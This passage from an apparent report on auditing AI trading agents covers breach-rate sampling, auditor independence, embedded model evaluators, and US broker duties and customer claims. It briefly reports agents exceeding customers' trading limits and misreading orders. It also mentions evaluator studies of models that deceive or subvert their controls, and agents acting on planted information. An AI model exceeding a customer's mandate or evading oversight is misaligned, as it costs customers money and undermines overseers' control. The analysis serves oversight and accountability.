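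The results also depend on the standard. Hygentra required at least 95 percent of losses by value to fall within the stops, and all four agents met this. But one agent exceeded its stop by more than a small tolerance on 12.5 percent of its losing trades. That agent could have failed a standard that counted trades rather than money.

The profits are also fragile. The average position gained 0.05 percent after an assumed fee of 0.09 percent, so another 0.05 percentage points of costs would have erased the gain. The records do not reliably include funding costs, which are regular payments between traders who hold this kind of contract. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change prevented the software from carrying out stops. Without the 30 affected trades, one agent's small total gain becomes a loss. An outsider with only the trade prices would not have known that the stops were off.

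All the authors work for Hygentra, which paid for the study and markets its agents to retail investors and brokers. The study is therefore a self-assessment rather than an audit. Naja and colleagues published the trade data and code, so anyone can rerun the tests. Rerunning them can reveal arithmetic errors but not missing trades, and two of Hygentra's tables differ by 19 positions. An auditor with the account addresses could compare the 483 real orders with Hyperliquid's public records, but the simulated trades exist only in Hygentra's records.

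### What a clean sample proves

An auditor with full access may still have too many trades to read. Suppose an agent has made 50,000 trades, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds no breach of the mandate. The auditor can then say, with 95 percent confidence, that the breach rate is below about 1 percent, but can't rule out breaches among the trades that weren't checked.

If 1 percent of the 50,000 trades, or 500, were breaches, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of containing none. A clean sample would be surprising if the breach rate were any higher, so it is compatible with up to about 500 breaches.

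As a shortcut, the auditor can estimate the ceiling on the breach rate by dividing 3 by the number of trades checked. To lower the ceiling from 500 breaches to 50, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 trades and again find nothing wrong.

The auditor has to choose the trades at random, because faults often come in clusters. Hygentra's agent exceeded its position limit only between 19 February and 18 March, so an auditor who read every trade from April onward would have found no breach of that limit. Some breaches also can't be detected from a single trade. To see that an agent had seven positions open, the auditor needs a record of every position open at that moment, not just the sampled one.

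An auditor does not need to sample trades to check simple limits, because software can compare all 50,000 trades with a $500 cap in seconds. Sampling is for rules that require someone to read the evidence, such as "buy only on good news". Even then, the auditor should check all of the largest trades and sample the rest, since one $10,000 breach may matter more than 500 $1 breaches.

### When the model changes after the audit

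The 1 percent ceiling applies only to trades the agent has already made. Suppose the model provider updates the model without notice the day after the audit ends, and the new version breaks the mandate on 2 percent of trades. The next 50,000 trades will include about 1,000 breaches, twice the ceiling, and the developer may still be showing customers the audit report, which describes the old model.

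A developer can watch for this by saving, say, 200 past decisions and rerunning them every week. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the developer should check whether the share of matching decisions has changed from its usual level. If 95 percent normally match and only 80 percent match this week, something has changed.

Rare breaches are much harder to catch this way. If an update raised the breach rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the 200 cases would contain two breaches on average, and about one time in seven they would contain none.

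Even if the model stays the same, the developer may edit the prompt, or the broker may add a tool that lets the agent trade options. An audit report should therefore list the model version, prompt, tools and dates it covers, and lapse when the model, prompt or tools change significantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, calls for continuous assurance rather than a single inspection.

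Evidence about controls outside the model stays valid longer than evidence about the model itself. For example, an audit of a $500 cap that the broker enforces is valid until the broker changes the cap, but if the cap exists only in the agent's prompt, the audit may be out of date within a day.

### Independence, payment and publication

An auditor who profits when the agent does well can't be trusted to report that it did badly. Similarly, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that people who assess the company's models should not own equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Auditors of trading agents also should not earn a share of the trading fees or trade on what they learn. An auditor who knows that an agent is about to buy a small stock for 1,000 customers could buy it first.

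Personal ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies accountants' rules to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under those rules, an accountant who has lived with or dated someone under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges concludes that it might have to recuse itself under such rules. The same problem could arise in audits of trading agents, because few people yet understand both language models and brokerage records, and many of them will know one another.

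Cost largely determines who can commission an audit. If an auditor charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes per trade, reviewing a sample of 300 trades costs $15,000. That is almost nine times the average balance of about $1,700 among Robinhood's agent customers. If 1,000 customers of the same service split the cost, each would pay $15. A customer who wrote her own instructions in ChatGPT has nobody to share the cost with, because no one else has quite the same agent. Her only realistic option is automatic checks of her account records.

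The developer will most likely pay for the audit, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of this "auditee pays" model and the alternatives to it. For trading agents, the platform could charge every developer a fee and choose the auditors itself, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. But a platform that earns money from orders has its own reason not to want an auditor to report that an agent trades too much, so it would be better for an outside body to assign the auditors.

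The published report doesn't need to include customers' trades or the developer's prompt. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own evaluators, who can examine confidential material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Disclosing too much can also hurt customers. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that traders can exploit agents with public wallets by anticipating their orders and trading first. An auditor could avoid this by publishing trade details only after a delay.

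The auditor's report needs to state what the auditor could and could not see. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. A finding of no breaches is much weaker evidence if the developer chose which logs to provide.

### Standards and certificates

An audit also needs a standard, so that two auditors with the same records reach the same verdict. Ren and colleagues compared the main texts on AI and algorithmic trading from financial supervisors in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada. They found that none prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions.

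Some existing standards cover part of what an auditor of trading agents would need to check. The Global Investment Performance Standards set rules for how investment firms calculate and present returns, which would help prevent cherry-picked results. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems.

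None of the three is designed to certify that a particular agent obeyed a particular customer. A developer could have a clean SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate while its agent broke that customer's $500 limit every day. A customer who sees a badge on a developer's website should check what the auditor examined and when.

Until there is an accepted standard for agents, an auditor can write one for each job. For the $500 limit, the standard would have to specify how many breaches count as a failure and whether the limit applies to the purchase price or the current value, because a $450 holding can grow to $550 without another trade. The auditor and the client should agree on these points before anyone looks at the trades. Otherwise, the client could choose whichever definition gives a pass.

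### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, the two largest providers of models for trading agents began giving outsiders much deeper access, but for a different purpose. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive details.

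OpenAI followed in November, introducing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

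OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors.

Publication terms have nevertheless improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. Apollo Research now has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. An auditor of trading agents should ask for the same right, which would not require the developer to reveal trade secrets.

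These evaluators study the risks of the models, not customers' trades. If they found that a model tends to deceive the people overseeing it, a platform would have good reason to restrict agents that use it. But they would not learn whether one customer's agent bought $800 of stock instead of $100, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can give them access to the broker's records.

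## Who has a legal duty to check in the United States

No US securities rule deals specifically with AI agents that customers connect to their own accounts, but some of brokers' older duties still apply. The duties that begin when a broker receives an order apply no matter who or what composed it, while those that begin when a broker gives advice usually don't, because the advice comes from the customer's agent.

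| Duty | What triggers it | When the customer brought the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision (FINRA Rule 3110) | Doing business as a broker | Covers the business of taking agents' orders, but not the agent itself |
| Market access controls (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Having or providing access to an exchange | Applies to the broker whose exchange access the order uses |
| Books and records (SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | Receiving orders and business communications | Applies to what reaches the broker, but not to the agent's prompts or reasoning |
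| Best execution (FINRA Rule 5310) | Trading for a customer | Applies in full, but only to the quality of the execution |
| Regulation Best Interest | Recommending a security, strategy or account to a retail customer | Applies only if the broker recommends something |
| Customer-data protection (Regulation S-P) | Holding customers' information | Applies to the broker's systems, but probably not to the AI company the customer chose |

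### Supervision and market access

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker to supervise its "associated persons", roughly its staff and the people who control it. A customer's agent is not one of them, so the broker doesn't have to supervise it as it would a salesperson. But the rule also requires written procedures to supervise "the types of business in which it engages". Robinhood's business now includes taking orders from outside agents, so it needs procedures for that, such as one specifying who responds if hundreds of agents start sending faulty orders at once.

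A licensed supervisor must also review the firm's securities transactions, although FINRA lets firms use risk to decide which trades to examine closely. As part of its regular reviews, the firm must periodically examine customer accounts for "irregularities or abuses". The rule has no exception for accounts that software trades, so a broker that never examined its agent accounts would have trouble showing that it complied.

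The rule is narrower on market manipulation, because the search it requires for insider trading and manipulation covers only accounts linked to the firm, its staff and their families. Brokers watch ordinary customers' trading mainly because of other rules. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers to supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative patterns, and it cites a requirement that a broker's own staff register if they design trading algorithms. That requirement doesn't cover an outside developer, even if its agent trades for thousands of the broker's customers.

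The market access rule comes closest to a duty to check an agent's orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers with direct access to exchanges, including those that provide access to "customers or other persons". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the broker's controls to be designed to block orders that exceed preset credit limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. These controls should catch an agent that gets stuck and sends the same $100 purchase fifty times in a minute. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

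The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A limit the customer types into ChatGPT therefore doesn't count towards the broker's compliance, and neither does FinAgent Orchestration's $25 cap on orders. A broker can assign some regulatory checks to a customer by written contract, but only if the customer is also a registered broker.

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to "persons and accounts pre-approved and authorized" by it. Approving the customer and her account is probably enough, because the agent is not a person, but the rule could also be read as requiring the broker to approve each agent.

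The rule does little for the customer whose agent spent $800 on 100 shares instead of buying $100 worth, because the rule's financial controls limit the broker's own exposure and her balance covers the order. The duty may not be Robinhood's. If Robinhood sends an order to a trading firm, and that firm uses its own membership to place the order on an exchange, the rule applies to the trading firm.

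### Records and execution

SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to record every customer order, whether or not it fills. The record includes the order's terms, the account, the time the broker received it, and any change or cancellation. It must also identify any other person who entered the order "on behalf of the customer", or note that the customer entered it electronically. An AI agent's order fits neither description well, but because the agent is not a person, a broker can probably record the order as the customer's own. The SEC could make agent orders much easier to find by telling brokers to mark them.

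Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep certain records for at least three years, including orders, business communications and evidence that a customer gave someone discretion over an account. An agent's requests to the broker are arguably business communications, and the customer's authorisation of the agent is arguably evidence of discretion, so a careful broker would keep both. A model provider, however, may delete its log of the same trade after 30 days.

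Neither rule requires a broker to obtain records it never had. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* interprets the record-keeping rules more broadly, arguing that a brokerage must be able to reconstruct everything an automated system did and that keeping only its outputs is not enough. This interpretation goes further than FINRA's wording, and it concerns systems that the brokerage runs. If it applied to customers' agents, brokers would have to get prompts and logs from AI companies they have no contract with.

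FINRA Rule 5310, the best execution rule, requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a trade, so that the customer gets as favorable a price as conditions allow. The rule protects trades placed by an agent the same way it protects any others. FINRA enforces it against online brokers. Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it failed to properly review the quality of customers' stock trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

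However, a broker can give an agent excellent prices on trades the agent should never have made. The agent described earlier lost $9,000 in 60 days because it made 30 round trips a day. If better execution had halved its trading costs, the agent would still have lost $4,500.

### Recommendations and customer data

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account. The regulation doesn't define "recommendation". To decide whether a communication is one, the SEC considers whether it could reasonably be seen as a "call to action" and how closely the broker tailored it to the customer.

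If Claude suggests a stock to a customer and sends the order to Robinhood, Robinhood has not made a recommendation. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) describes a broker's salespeople using ChatGPT to choose stocks for customers. Their recommendations must still be in the customer's best interest. Whether the same text from a model triggers this best-interest duty therefore depends on who gives it to the customer.

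Regulation S-P requires written policies for protecting customer information, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. Since December 2025, amendments have also required larger brokers to oversee service providers and to notify customers of certain data breaches within 30 days.

Under these rules, a service provider is a company that gets customer information by providing services to the broker. Anthropic fit that description in the staff test of Robinhood's in-app agent, where it processed data under a contract with Robinhood. If a customer connects Claude herself, Anthropic is providing a service to her, so Robinhood probably has no duty to oversee Anthropic, even though Anthropic receives much the same data.

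Robinhood still has to protect its own side of the connection, for example by checking logins and securing the tokens that agents present. Regulation S-P lets a broker share a customer's information with her consent, which is probably why Robinhood can let an agent read all her accounts even though it trades in only one. Robinhood could let customers limit that access, but the regulation doesn't clearly require it to.

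### The platform's argument

Robinhood's disclosures amount to an argument for having no duty to vet outside agents:

- The account is self-directed, so the customer makes the investment decisions.
- The customer chose the agent.
- The broker recommended neither the agent nor its trades.
- Therefore, the broker has no duty to check whether the agent is fit to trade.

Courts have long accepted that a broker ordinarily has no duty to monitor an account in which the customer makes the decisions, or to give continuing advice about it. A federal appeals court held this in 2002 when it overturned a $111.5 million verdict against Bear Stearns. The customer, Henryk de Kwiatkowski, had sued after losing heavily on currencies.

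**The account is self-directed.** This is true of a customer who tells her agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2 percent. It is less true of one who asks for a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers, because she makes one decision and the agent makes the rest. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", but it disclosed at launch that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing", because an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one.

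The platform could reply that brokers already take orders from outside advisers and relatives who have a customer's permission to trade, and don't direct those trades either. But an outside adviser usually has its own regulator, and a relative can explain the trade or be sued. An AI agent can't be sued, and if the customer built it, there may be no other firm involved. These differences are a good reason for Congress or the SEC to create a duty to vet agents, but they don't show that the duty exists now.

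Even in a self-directed account, a broker has to look into a customer's finances and experience before approving her to trade options. In 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million for failures that included using automated "bots" to approve customers for options with little human oversight. This duty matters here because Robinhood now allows outside agents to trade options, but it requires Robinhood to vet the customer, not her agent. A novice should not get approval on the basis of her agent's skill.

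**The customer chose the agent.** This is mostly true of outside agents. Robinhood lists some AI products that work with its connection, but customers can use any compatible product, so the list is weak evidence that Robinhood endorses the products on it.

It is much less true of agents inside the app, because Robinhood chose which models to offer. Robinhood also advertises these agents as ready to scan the market and trade, and offers extra tools for them. In the staff test, Robinhood approved third-party add-ons before testers could install them, though it didn't verify their content. A broker that selects suppliers and approves add-ons is doing some vetting, and FINRA expects brokers to oversee suppliers that do work for them.

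Robinhood's marketing complicates the argument that the broker recommended nothing. Its launch announcement suggested that an agent could "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities" in AI or semiconductors, and that an active trader could have one buy "oversold stocks". Its support page includes the sample instruction about little-known AI suppliers, with a note that the examples are not recommendations. The note helps Robinhood but doesn't settle the matter, because regulators consider a communication's effect as well as its label.

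These examples probably aren't recommendations. Robinhood published them for everyone, and they leave the choice of stocks to the agent. The best counterargument is that Regulation Best Interest also covers investment strategies, and buying oversold stocks is one. Even so, a general description of a well-known strategy is closer to education than to advice. It would be different if Robinhood noticed that a customer owned several chip stocks and sent her a phone notification offering an agent to buy more, because that message would be personal and would urge her to act.

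Massachusetts tested this boundary in 2020, when it accused Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade, in breach of the state's conduct standard for brokers. Robinhood paid $7.5 million in 2024 to settle that case and another over a data breach. A settlement sets no precedent, but a platform that promotes agent trading heavily shouldn't assume that the label "self-directed" will protect it.

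FINRA's advertising rules apply even without a recommendation. They prohibit false and misleading statements, so Robinhood's promise to review what customers asked their agents to do has to be accurate. A disclaimer elsewhere in the announcement doesn't correct an inaccurate promise.

The platform is therefore probably right that current US law doesn't require a broker to vet an outside agent's skill or the quality of its trading decisions. But the broker still has duties that don't depend on whether it gives advice, including those on supervision, market access, records, execution and data security. The customer can't waive these in a contract, because Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it or FINRA's rules. A statement that Robinhood does not "supervise" agents therefore can't remove any duty the law imposes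 on it.

### When a developer might have to register

A developer may have its own duties if it counts as an investment adviser. Debevoise explains that the Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A customer who builds an agent for her own account is not an adviser, because she advises nobody else.

A company that charges $20 a month for an agent that chooses stocks for each subscriber is in a much weaker position. It gets paid, it does this as a business, and its product gives individual advice. Its best defense is that it sells only software and that each subscriber's instructions determine the trades. That defense works for an agent that follows a subscriber's 2 percent rule, but not for one that reads her holdings and decides what she should buy.

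The company might also claim to be a publisher. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register because its advice was impersonal, but advice based on one subscriber's account is hard to describe as impersonal.

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have a better argument against registration. They typically charge the same subscription whether a customer asks about stocks or recipes, so they can say they are not in the business of investment advice and are not paid for it. But advice doesn't have to be a company's main business to count, and one model may be choosing stocks for thousands of people. The case for registration would be much stronger if a provider advertised its model as a portfolio manager or earned a fee on each trade.

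Debevoise warns that the developer or operator of a tool that helps people place trades could also count as a broker, depending on how the tool works. A broker is someone in the business of "effecting" securities transactions for others. A developer that sends orders to a subscriber's existing broker can argue that the registered broker does the regulated work. Taking a share of each trade's fees would weaken this argument, because regulators traditionally treat such pay as a sign that someone is acting as a broker.

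Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog in July 2026, consider both questions unsettled. They say the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool, and they think the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement. A developer could therefore operate for years before learning it should have registered.

A recent SEC staff statement offers developers little relief from broker registration. Jones Day's *SEC Staff Carves Out a Path* explains that on 13 April 2026, the staff set out when providers of certain crypto trading interfaces can operate without registering as brokers. The statement covers software that helps people trade crypto securities from wallets they control themselves. It will lapse on 13 April 2031 unless the SEC acts.

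The statement does not cover an agent that buys ordinary shares through Robinhood, because the assets are not crypto and the customer does not hold them in her own wallet. Many crypto agents would not qualify either, because the relief is unavailable to providers that recommend investments, take or route orders, or have access to users' funds, and a typical trading agent's developer does at least one of these.

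The statement is more useful for showing where the staff draws the line. It lets interface providers charge users a uniform percentage of each transaction, which Jones Day calls a significant departure from the traditional approach. A developer could ask for the same treatment for agents, but would have to explain why software that chooses trades resembles software that only displays options.

A registered adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty and must keep records that regulators can inspect. If an agent's developer registered as an adviser, examiners could inspect its logs, which are often some of the best evidence about a trade.

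### What FINRA has advised

FINRA has advised brokers to keep the kinds of records that would help with monitoring third-party agents, but mainly for agents the brokers use themselves. The *GenAI* chapter of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the results. For agents, it suggests tracking their actions, monitoring their access to systems and data, limiting what they can do, and deciding where a human should intervene.

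These are suggestions, and FINRA addressed the advice on agents to "firms exploring and developing AI agents". FINRA published the chapter in December 2025, before Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents. The chapter lists risks that apply equally to customers' agents, such as an agent exceeding its user's authority or taking steps that are hard to trace. But the fact that these risks apply to outside agents doesn't oblige the broker to keep those agents' logs.

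FINRA's next statement had the same scope. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, gives observations from talks with brokers about their own use of agents. It was published on 27 January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Ruppert listed six types of agent, including "trade execution agents" that analyse markets and carry out transactions, and specified that the post created no new requirements.

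FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026, six months after Robinhood's launch. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail, and establishing who has authority to shut them down.

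This advice also appears to concern firms' own agents. Almazora presents it alongside figures on firms' use of AI and doesn't mention agents that customers connect. The advice to keep agents out of trading systems is stronger evidence, because applying it to customers' agents would rule out Robinhood's product, and FINRA would presumably have said so plainly if it had meant to do that.

A broker could still apply most of FINRA's suggestions to customers' outside agents. It can log every request an agent makes, let customers limit the data the agent reads, and name the employee who can disconnect it. FINRA could clarify which suggestions apply to these agents, but so far it has not.

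Bank regulators haven't filled the gap. The model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes agentic AI, and it applies to banks rather than brokers.

### What a customer who loses money can claim

A customer who loses money because of an agent's decision has no automatic right to get it back. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

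The insurance that protects brokerage accounts doesn't cover an agent's mistakes either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover investments that fall in value or claims about bad advice. If Robinhood failed and 100 of her shares were missing, SIPC would try to restore them, but it wouldn't compensate her if an agent had bought those shares by mistake.

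She is also unlikely to undo the trade by arguing that software placed it. Federal law on electronic contracts recognises agreements that involve "electronic agents" if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A customer who connected the agent and gave it permission to trade will struggle to show that its order was not hers.

A customer's best claims against the broker concern the broker's own mistakes, such as filling the wrong quantity, accepting an order after she disconnected the agent, or ignoring a limit she had set in its app. A claim over a stolen token would depend on whether the broker missed warning signs or the customer was careless with her login. A claim that the broker should have noticed the agent's poor judgment is much weaker, given the Bear Stearns decision.

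A customer should complain in writing through the broker's official channel, not in a chat with the agent. The supervision rule requires brokers to capture, acknowledge and respond to written complaints.

If that fails, the dispute will normally go to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge and jury. Customers can't sue under most of the duties discussed above, which regulators enforce instead. So a customer would usually have to claim negligence, breach of contract or misrepresentation, and could use the broker's breach of a rule as evidence of carelessness.

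A customer has a reasonable claim against the developer if its software changed her instruction or if it lied about an agent's past returns. Either claim would depend on the developer's own records. The developer's terms may limit what she can recover, though state consumer law can override some of these limits.

She might also recover her fees if the developer should have registered as an adviser. In 1979, the Supreme Court allowed clients to cancel contracts that violate the Investment Advisers Act and recover what they paid under them, but not to claim damages for trading losses. If she paid $20 a month, she might recover $240 for the year, but this claim would not cover the $9,000 she lost.

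A customer's claim against the model provider is probably her weakest. She would have to show that the provider owed her a duty to prevent trading mistakes and that its model caused the loss. She also probably accepted terms that limit the provider's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped it at the greater of $100 and the past year's fees.

The customer could also face claims. The Husch Blackwell lawyers read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that customers are responsible for legal violations by their agents. But a contract with a broker doesn't determine whether someone broke the law. The federal ban on spoofing in futures markets, for instance, requires an intent to cancel the order, and the lawyers note that it is unclear whose intent counts when an autonomous agent places it. A customer who asked only for a profit has a much better defense than one who told her agent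 to fake demand.

For most customers, the cost of a claim matters more than its legal merits. If the stock in the $800 purchase falls 10 percent before the customer sells, she loses $80 instead of the $10 she would have lost on $100 worth. No lawyer will pursue the extra $70. Customers with the same complaint have better options as a group, because FINRA's rules don't let brokers use arbitration clauses to block class actions. FINRA can also order a broker to compensate customers, as it did in the 2021 Robinhood case, ordering about $12.6 million in restitution on top of the fine.

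## What members of Congress asked and how the SEC has responded

Less than a month after Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents, eight House Democrats asked the SEC what rules applied to them. In a letter of 23 June 2026, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), they asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. No reply was public by early December.

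Foster, of Illinois, and Brad Sherman, of California, led the letter. Each is the senior Democrat on a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees the SEC. A press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists six cosigners, for a total of eight signers. The law firm Orrick gives the same count in *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). Some copies of the letter show only seven because they omit Brittany Pettersen, whom the press release lists as a cosigner.

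The lawmakers did not name a broker, but they repeated Robinhood's disclaimer almost word for word. They expected agents to expand from trading stocks to trading options, crypto, futures and event contracts, which are bets on outcomes such as elections. Robinhood had added options and crypto by November.

### The 13 questions

| What the lawmakers wanted to know about | Questions | What they asked |
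|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 1, 2 | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI companies, or give any approval, exemption or guidance for the launch? |
| Safeguards | 3, 5 | Does it require or recommend protections such as funding limits, order limits, trade approval or transaction logs? |
| Liability | 4, 6, 8 | What do AI developers owe investors, and does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? |
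| Registration | 7 | When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser? |
| Ability to audit | 9, 12 | Has the SEC analysed whether particular models can comply with securities law, or the risk that agents act on false or planted information? |
| Market-wide risk | 11 | Has it evaluated whether similar agents could cause herding or volatility? |
| Gaps in the law | 10, 13 | What rules cover AI developers' use of customer data, and does the SEC need new powers from Congress? |

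Seven of the questions (1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 11 and 12) are mainly about what the SEC has already done, so its staff could answer them from their own files. The other six are about how the law applies or should change. The SEC has more reason to be careful with those because its answers could affect enforcement cases and future rules.

Question 6 matters most to a customer who has connected an agent. The lawmakers ask whether her decision to connect it can "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's obligations, and they list nine, from supervision and record-keeping to privacy. Most of these obligations probably survive under current law, with Regulation Best Interest the main exception. A letter from the chairman would not have the force of a rule, but brokers' lawyers would read it closely.

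### Why the "audit" disclaimer was central

The lawmakers doubted that AI models have adequate safeguards for investors, "especially where brokerage platforms do not audit AI models" for compliance with securities law. Such auditing is one of the five activities Robinhood disclaims.

The lawmakers were worried because there may be nobody but the broker to audit an agent. AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation, so SEC examiners don't routinely inspect them. The lawmakers also describe the models' output as hard to reproduce and audit, so a fault missed before a trade may be hard to find afterwards. If the broker doesn't audit the agent, the agent can trade a customer's money without any regulated firm having examined it.

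The lawmakers write about auditing *models*, while Robinhood says it does not audit *agents*. The difference matters because compliance with securities law depends on the prompt, the tools and the customer's instructions as well as the model. In the simulated trading test described earlier, models had more orders rejected when told to trade aggressively. A broker that had tested a model only with cautious instructions before approving it would have learned little about how it would trade for a customer who wanted aggressive trading. So the SEC can't usefully answer question 9, on whether specific models can comply, without testing whole agents.

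Records would help an examiner more than a general assessment of a model, but the lawmakers ask about them only briefly. Question 5 mentions transaction logs, but a broker could meet a logging requirement with its own list of requests and orders, which doesn't contain the customer's prompt. Question 8 could be more useful, because the lawmakers ask whether agent providers must keep records of transactions and recommendations. If the SEC said yes, developers would have to keep some of the best evidence of why an agent traded. No question covers who would have to show those records to an outside auditor.

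### The proposal the SEC dropped

The lawmakers also encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in a rule it had proposed in July 2023 under Chairman Gary Gensler. The proposal dealt with conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics", meaning software that predicts or steers investors' behavior. One concern was that a broker's app could learn which messages make customers trade more and keep sending them, because the broker earns money on each trade even if the customer loses.

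The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to test such technology before using it with investors, and periodically afterwards. If a firm found a conflict that put its own interests ahead of investors', it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The firm would also have had to keep records of its testing and of how it handled any conflicts.

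Industry groups objected that the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025, soon after Atkins became chairman. In their 2026 letter, the lawmakers asked Atkins to take a second look at the issue, and they copied Peirce and Uyeda.

Even if the SEC agreed, the old text would do little about third-party agents, because it covered only technology that the firm itself used with investors. It would probably have covered Robinhood's in-app agent, and because Robinhood earns money from orders, the firm would then have had to test whether the agent traded more than customers needed. But when a customer connects Claude on her own, the broker isn't using Claude to deal with her, and would probably have had no duty to test it.

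The AI company could have its own conflicts of interest. For instance, a fund manager might pay it to have its model favor certain funds. The proposal applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so it would not have covered that payment unless the AI company was one itself. To deal with outside agents, the SEC would have to create a new duty for developers or require brokers to test products they did not choose.

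### Who deployed the agent?

Atkins had set out his approach in a May 2026 speech at a technology expo, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms must answer for "the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use them. He acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools, but he promised that the SEC would not dictate which models firms must use. He gave these as his own views, not the Commission's, so his statement about firms' responsibility is not an SEC rule.

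That part of the speech is headed "AI & Agentic Finance", but Atkins did not discuss an agent trading for a customer. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) argues that his principle settles only the easy case, where the broker builds the agent and offers it to customers. When the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the AI and the customer connects the two, it isn't clear who deployed the agent.

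Responsibility for the $800 purchase would depend on who deployed the agent. Suppose the customer had connected Claude to Robinhood, and Claude ordered 100 shares instead of $100 worth. If she deployed the agent, by connecting it and giving it permission to trade, then no firm deployed it, and she has nobody to hold responsible under a principle about firms. If Anthropic deployed it, by running the model, a firm is responsible, but probably not one that the SEC regulates. A separate developer that had built the agent would be a stronger candidate than Anthropic, though it may not be registered with the SEC either.

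Robinhood did deploy one tool, the connection itself, which includes the descriptions the model reads before it places an order. If the order form had a field called "amount" that could mean dollars or shares, the mistaken order would be partly an outcome of Robinhood's tool, and Robinhood should answer for it under Atkins's principle. If the field was clearly labeled "number of shares" and Claude filled it in wrongly, Robinhood's tool worked as it should.

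This is probably the most sensible reading of the principle, but under it no firm is responsible for most bad trades by outside agents. A broader reading would make the broker responsible for everything an agent does through the connection. That would protect customers better, but it would also hold brokers responsible for strategies they never saw, which courts have long declined to do for self-directed accounts.

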